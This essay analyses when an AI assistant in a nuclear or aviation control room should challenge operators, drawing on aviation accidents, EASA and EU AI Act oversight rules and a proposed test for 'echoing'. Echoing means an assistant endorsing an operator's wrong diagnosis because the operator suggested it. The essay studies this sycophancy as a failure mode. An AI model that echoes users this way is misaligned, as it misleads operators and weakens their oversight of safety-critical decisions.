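Even an assistant that judges independently should not necessarily raise every disagreement, because most of its objections to an expert crew will be mistaken. As calculated earlier, if a crew gets 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, an independent assistant that is right 90 percent of the time will raise 18 good challenges and 98 bad ones, so only about 16 percent of its challenges will be justified.

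This is the base-rate problem, which affects any test for something rare. The odds that a decision is wrong start at 1 to 49, and an objection from a 90 percent accurate assistant raises them to 9 to 49. For half of its challenges to be justified, the assistant would have to be right 98 percent of the time, as often as the crew. Decisions that an expert crew gets wrong are probably hard for the assistant too, so it would probably catch fewer of them than the example assumes. If it caught only 10 of the 20 errors and still objected to 98 right decisions, about 9 percent of its challenges would be justified.

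### A threshold for speaking up

A challenge that is probably mistaken can still be worth raising if the error it might correct is serious enough. Working out when requires six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the operator is wrong, given everything the assistant has to go on
- *h*, the chance that a challenge leads a mistaken operator to correct the error
- *L*, the loss avoided by correcting it
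- *c*, the cost of the interruption
- *m*, the chance that a challenge misleads an operator who was right
- *K*, the loss if it does

If the operator is wrong, a challenge saves hL on average. If the operator is right, it loses mK on average. The interruption costs c either way. The assistant should therefore challenge when

phL > c + (1 − p)mK

which rearranges to

p > (c + mK) ÷ (hL + mK)

Suppose L and K are both 100, c is 1, h is 0.6 and m is 0.1. The threshold is then 11/70, or about 0.157. The share of the assistant's objections that are correct is 0.155, just below the threshold. Over all 116 challenges, the crew corrects 10.8 errors on average, which prevents a loss of 1,080 units. But the interruptions lose 116 units, and the 9.8 right decisions that the assistant spoils lose another 980, so the net loss is 16 units.

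That is so close to zero that a slightly different guess would reverse it. The more useful result is how far the threshold moves when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 15.7% |
| Giving way needlessly does almost no harm (K = 1) | 1.8% |
| Giving way needlessly does ten times the harm (K = 1,000) | 63% |
| Mistaken operators accept half as many challenges (h = 0.3) | 27.5% |
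| The assistant asks a mild question (h = 0.4, m = 0.02, c = 0.5) | 6.0% |

The second and third rows quantify the difference at Three Mile Island between needlessly closing the block valve and needlessly cutting back the emergency injection.

Better evidence raises *p* instead of lowering the threshold. Suppose the assistant speaks only when a second instrument supports its objection, and that this instrument supports an objection to 80 percent of the crew's wrong decisions and 10 percent of the right ones. If the instrument's errors are unrelated to the assistant's, the assistant still makes about 14 of the 18 justified challenges but only about 10 of the 98 unjustified ones. Around 60 percent of the remaining challenges are justified, and the net loss of 16 becomes a gain of about 740. However, the assistant stays silent about nearly four errors it had noticed.

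A question lowers the threshold because it interrupts less and is less likely to make a correct operator change a decision. It also corrects fewer errors, so it isn't always the better choice. With the figures in the table, silence is best when *p* is below 6 percent, a question between 6 and 30 percent, and a direct statement above 30 percent. The 116 original disagreements would therefore be worth raising as questions, for a gain of about 470 units, although they were not quite worth raising as statements.

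The formula needs a realistic value for *p*, which a language model's own statement of confidence may not provide. A plant could instead estimate *p* from a record of how often each type of challenge turned out to be justified. People would also have to set L and K, since these are judgements about what harm matters.

The other weakness is that the formula treats each challenge on its own. An operator who has heard ten false alarms will probably pay less attention to the next alarm. If distrust halved both *h* and *m*, the threshold would rise only slightly, to about 17 percent, even though the crew in the example would correct about 5 errors instead of 11.

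### Ground-proximity warnings

Aviation has half a century of experience with machine warnings that contradict a crew. A ground-proximity warning sounds when an aircraft under normal control is about to fly into terrain. A needless climb uses some fuel and a few minutes, whereas hitting a mountain destroys the aircraft. Suppose L is 10,000, K is 10 and c is 1, and crews respond to nine in ten warnings, whether true or false. The threshold is then about 0.1 percent, so a warning would be worth giving even if about 900 in every 901 were false, as long as crews kept responding.

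The US Federal Aviation Administration made ground proximity warning systems compulsory on large airliners in the mid-1970s. The first systems used a radio altimeter to measure the aircraft's height above the ground directly below and how fast that height was shrinking. Rising ground under a normal approach could set them off, and pilots learned to distrust them and did not always respond. In November 1983, an Avianca Boeing 747 approaching Madrid hit a series of hills after its crew failed to respond adequately to the warning, killing 181 people.

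The early systems also could not look ahead, so they warned late about steep mountains. In December 1995, the crew of American Airlines Flight 965 got a warning about 12 seconds before the plane hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. They began to climb immediately but had left the speed brakes extended. The crash killed 159 people.

A newer generation of terrain warning systems, introduced in the 1990s, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn up to about a minute ahead. Airliners now fly into terrain far less often, although navigation and training improved over the same years, so the new warnings don't account for all of the decline. Better evidence let these systems catch more errors with fewer false alarms, which adjusting the warning threshold could not have achieved.

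A good record doesn't guarantee that a crew will believe a particular warning. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia approached Mount Salak in cloud. The captain switched off the terrain warning because he assumed its map was wrong, and all 45 people on board died. Indonesian investigators found in a simulation that the crew could have avoided the mountain by responding within 24 seconds of the first warning. As on Aeroperú Flight 603, the captain was so sure of his position that he explained away the evidence against it.

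### Two authorities at Überlingen

The collision-avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, first announces that traffic is close and then, if the danger grows, tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were on converging paths at 36,000 feet above southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict-alert system. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the planes' onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

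The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. But the controller had told the crew to descend, and he repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, attributed the collision to flawed guidance as well as to the crew. It found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as a primary means of avoiding collisions. A similar conflict had occurred over Japan in January 2001, when one of two Japan Airlines crews followed a controller's instruction instead of its TCAS advisory. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, and about 100 people were hurt.

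In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, clarified that pilots should follow a TCAS advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Controllers must not try to redirect an aircraft that is responding to one. Giving TCAS priority made sense because it measures the other aircraft directly, coordinates with it, and deals with only one type of danger. Its advice is also safe only if each crew can count on the other to follow it, so it would be unsafe to let each pilot choose between TCAS and the controller.

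A language-model assistant in a control room has none of these advantages, so the accident doesn't justify obeying one. But it is a reason to decide in advance what operators should do when the assistant contradicts a written procedure or a supervisor. The Zurich controller couldn't see the instructions TCAS had given the crews, and TCAS had no information about his. An assistant's challenge should appear where the whole crew can see it, because a supervisor who doesn't know about it may give a conflicting order.

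### From a question to an intervention

Junior crew members have long found it hard to object to someone who may be right and has the authority to overrule them. On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 began its take-off from Washington in snow. Ice had blocked a probe in each engine, so the main thrust gauges read too high. The first officer said that something did not seem right, then that it was not right. The captain told him it was, and the first officer conceded that maybe it was. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac, killing 78 people.

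The first officer raised the right concern, but he never proposed stopping or named the gauge that contradicted the thrust reading. Airlines now train crews to make an objection progressively more specific and forceful. In one widely taught version, which the former airline captain Robert Besco called PACE, a crew member *probes* with a question, *alerts* the captain to the anomaly, *challenges* the plan and finally gives an *emergency* warning. Many airlines also let a pilot take control if the aircraft is in danger and the other pilot fails to respond to repeated calls.

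An assistant can copy the first steps fairly easily. If a relief valve may be stuck open, the assistant could ask whether anyone has checked the temperature downstream, then state that the pipe is hot and the pressure is low, and then propose closing the block valve. If the operator is overloaded, it could send the same message to the shift supervisor.

An assistant should not repeat objections the way a person would. When a junior officer risks a rebuke to object a second time, the captain learns how worried that officer is. An assistant risks nothing by repeating itself, so a second objection tells the operator nothing new unless the evidence has changed. In the numerical example, suppose the assistant has stated all 116 objections. Mistaken operators stand firm in 7.2 of the 18 justified cases, and correct operators stand firm in 88.2 of the other 98. The chance that an operator who stands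 firm is wrong is therefore under 8 percent, compared with 16 percent across all 116 cases, and well below the threshold for repeating the objection.

A new reading can justify escalation. Suppose the assistant asked questions and the operators kept to their decisions. About 10 percent of those decisions would be wrong. If a second instrument then gave a reading that is eight times as likely when the operator is wrong as when the operator is right, the chance that the operator is wrong would rise to 47 percent, enough to justify a direct statement. A growing hazard can also justify escalation, because L rises as the core loses water, even if *p* stays the same.

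The last step, intervention, should be left to a separate system. At Three Mile Island, an automatic protection system shut down the reactor eight seconds into the accident. Engineers design and test such systems for a few defined conditions. An assistant that infers a diagnosis from many readings and conversations can make a much wider range of mistakes, and giving it control would leave the operator no chance to catch them.

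### What it means for a person to be in charge

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* reports general agreement in the research literature that a person should be in charge of a team that includes AI, for ethical and practical reasons. People are legally and morally responsible for their actions, and they work better when they are engaged. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (De Vos, 2026) reports that two pilots' groups, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, also insist on human control in a joint position paper.

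That principle doesn't settle a case like Überlingen, where two people and a machine all had some claim to authority. It also leaves open how much control a person really has. A NATO working group, which the National Academies cite, lists five conditions for meaningful control: freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

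An operator with an echoing assistant could seem to meet all five and still have a problem with the fourth. The operator is free to reject the advice and has time to consider it, but the assistant's agreement makes a mistaken view of the plant look better supported than it is. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review can become a formality when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, but it identifies the right things to check. They recommend verifying high-risk actions through a separate channel, which would help against an echo only if the operator's theory did not reach that channel too.

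### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in describing an assistant that challenges its user. In the March 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA sets objectives for systems that collaborate with pilots or controllers:

| Objective | What the designer should provide |
|---|---|
| HF-01 | The system builds its own representation of the situation. |
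| HF-03 | The system supports a shared awareness of the situation, which should reflect the user's, and can modify its own on request. |
| HF-05 | In complex normal operations, the system identifies a suboptimal strategy and argues for a better one. It must also be able to accept a rejection. |
| HF-06 | In complex abnormal operations, the system shares its diagnosis, including the root cause, and can act on the user's arguments. |
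| HF-07 | When time is critical, the system detects poor decisions, alerts the user and assists. |
| HF-08 | The system proposes alternatives and supports its position. |

The reasoning behind HF-05 is close to the idea of a fixation error, in that users under stress may concentrate on one solution and have no capacity left to consider others. To meet the objective, EASA suggests that the system propose alternatives, with reasons and likely consequences, whenever its own solution differs from the user's. Such a system is a comparative critic and has the same weakness of treating a user's valid solution as a mistake. In the example at the start of this section, it would raise all 116 disagreements.

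HF-07 is even harder to meet. EASA accepts that a decision can be judged only by what the user knew at the time, and that a single decision need not be perfect if later ones can correct it. A system would have to take both into account in the few seconds available. EASA does at least recognise in another objective, HF-14, that interruptions can do harm. Under HF-14, a system speaking in natural language should not interrupt other communication, though an urgent message may take priority.

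HF-01 and HF-03 can conflict. A system with its own representation of the situation can disagree with a mistaken pilot. But if it changes that representation whenever the pilot asks, its next answer may just repeat the pilot's mistake. A safer design would store the pilot's version beside the original and show both. None of the objectives from HF-01 to HF-15 includes a test of whether the system's diagnosis changes when only the user's opinion changes.

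The guidance is also not binding, although EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. The objectives in the table apply to collaborative systems (Level 2B in EASA's scheme), so an assistant that only comments on decisions might fall into Level 1, where they do not apply. The March 2024 issue covered only machine learning and deep learning. EASA left generative language models, which it grouped with hybrid AI, for later issues.

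Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment. According to 120mAGL's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary for drone operators, the proposal's section on human-centred design covers explanation, shared awareness, task allocation and error management. The summary adds that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and hybrid AI with a high safety impact, which could leave out some of the language-model assistants that matter most. A second proposal, which the summary says is planned for 2026, would adapt the framework to airworthiness, flight operations and air traffic management.

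EASA's (2026) list of recent work for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities does not include that second proposal. It does include a proposed third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June and open for comment until 12 August. EASA says the third issue adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

In its conference paper, EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Regulators should read "independently" strictly, so that a pilot can't verify an assistant's conclusion by asking the same assistant again.

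### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the systems. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when it gives recommendations for people to act on.

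Article 14's requirement to make people aware of overreliance may not achieve much. In Skitka's experiment, neither a "Verify" label nor a warning that participants must check the aid did much to stop them from following wrong instructions. Article 14 also treats overreliance mainly as something the user does. An operator could understand automation bias and still accept an echo, because it looks like confirmation of their own thinking rather than an instruction from a machine.

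The article does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable this July. The requirements for high-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products under the sectoral laws in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

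Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so it could cover some AI at a nuclear plant. It is less clear whether it covers an assistant that only comments on an operator's diagnosis. That would depend on what the provider intends the assistant to do.

The Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law, but its Article 108 requires new aviation rules to take the high-risk requirements into account. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. Article 14 will therefore affect cockpit assistants mainly through EASA's interpretation of it.

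### Nuclear guidance and the missing test

Nuclear regulators have firm rules about authority but only general guidance about AI. US regulations allow only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, so an assistant could advise but not operate them. In September 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its Canadian and British counterparts jointly published non-binding principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators ask developers to consider human factors and to weigh a system's autonomy against the consequences of its failure.

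The most useful existing requirement may be an older one, *integrated system validation*. NUREG-0711, the Commission's guide for reviewing control-room design, calls for crews to work through realistic scenarios on a simulator with the complete set of displays and procedures. A regulator could ask for echo tests as part of this validation without a new law. But a validation that only counts successful scenarios might miss the problem, because competent crews would usually start with the right diagnosis and an echoing assistant would agree with it.

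None of the European provisions or nuclear guidance described here explicitly requires a test for echoing. General accuracy requirements do not ensure one, because a developer can measure accuracy with questions that contain no opinion. An assistant that answers all of those questions well can still give way to a confident operator.

The basic test needs no crew. A developer would give the assistant the same instrument readings several times, once with no opinion, once with a correct diagnosis and once with a plausible wrong one. If *e* is how often it reaches that wrong diagnosis unprompted, and *A* is how often it endorses it after the operator has suggested it, then

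estimated rate of echoing = (A − e) ÷ (1 − e)

An assistant that makes a mistake 10 percent of the time unprompted and 55 percent of the time after hearing it from the operator has an echo rate of one half. The test should also include cases in which the operator supplies a sound new reading, since an assistant could get an echo rate of zero by never changing its answer. Joint Activity Testing would then show what crews do with the assistant's replies.

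A regulator would still have to choose a pass mark, which should depend on how the plant uses the assistant. An echo rate of 10 percent might be tolerable when the assistant searches documents and an engineer reviews the results the next day. It would be harder to accept when the assistant's agreement could persuade a crew to leave a valve open.
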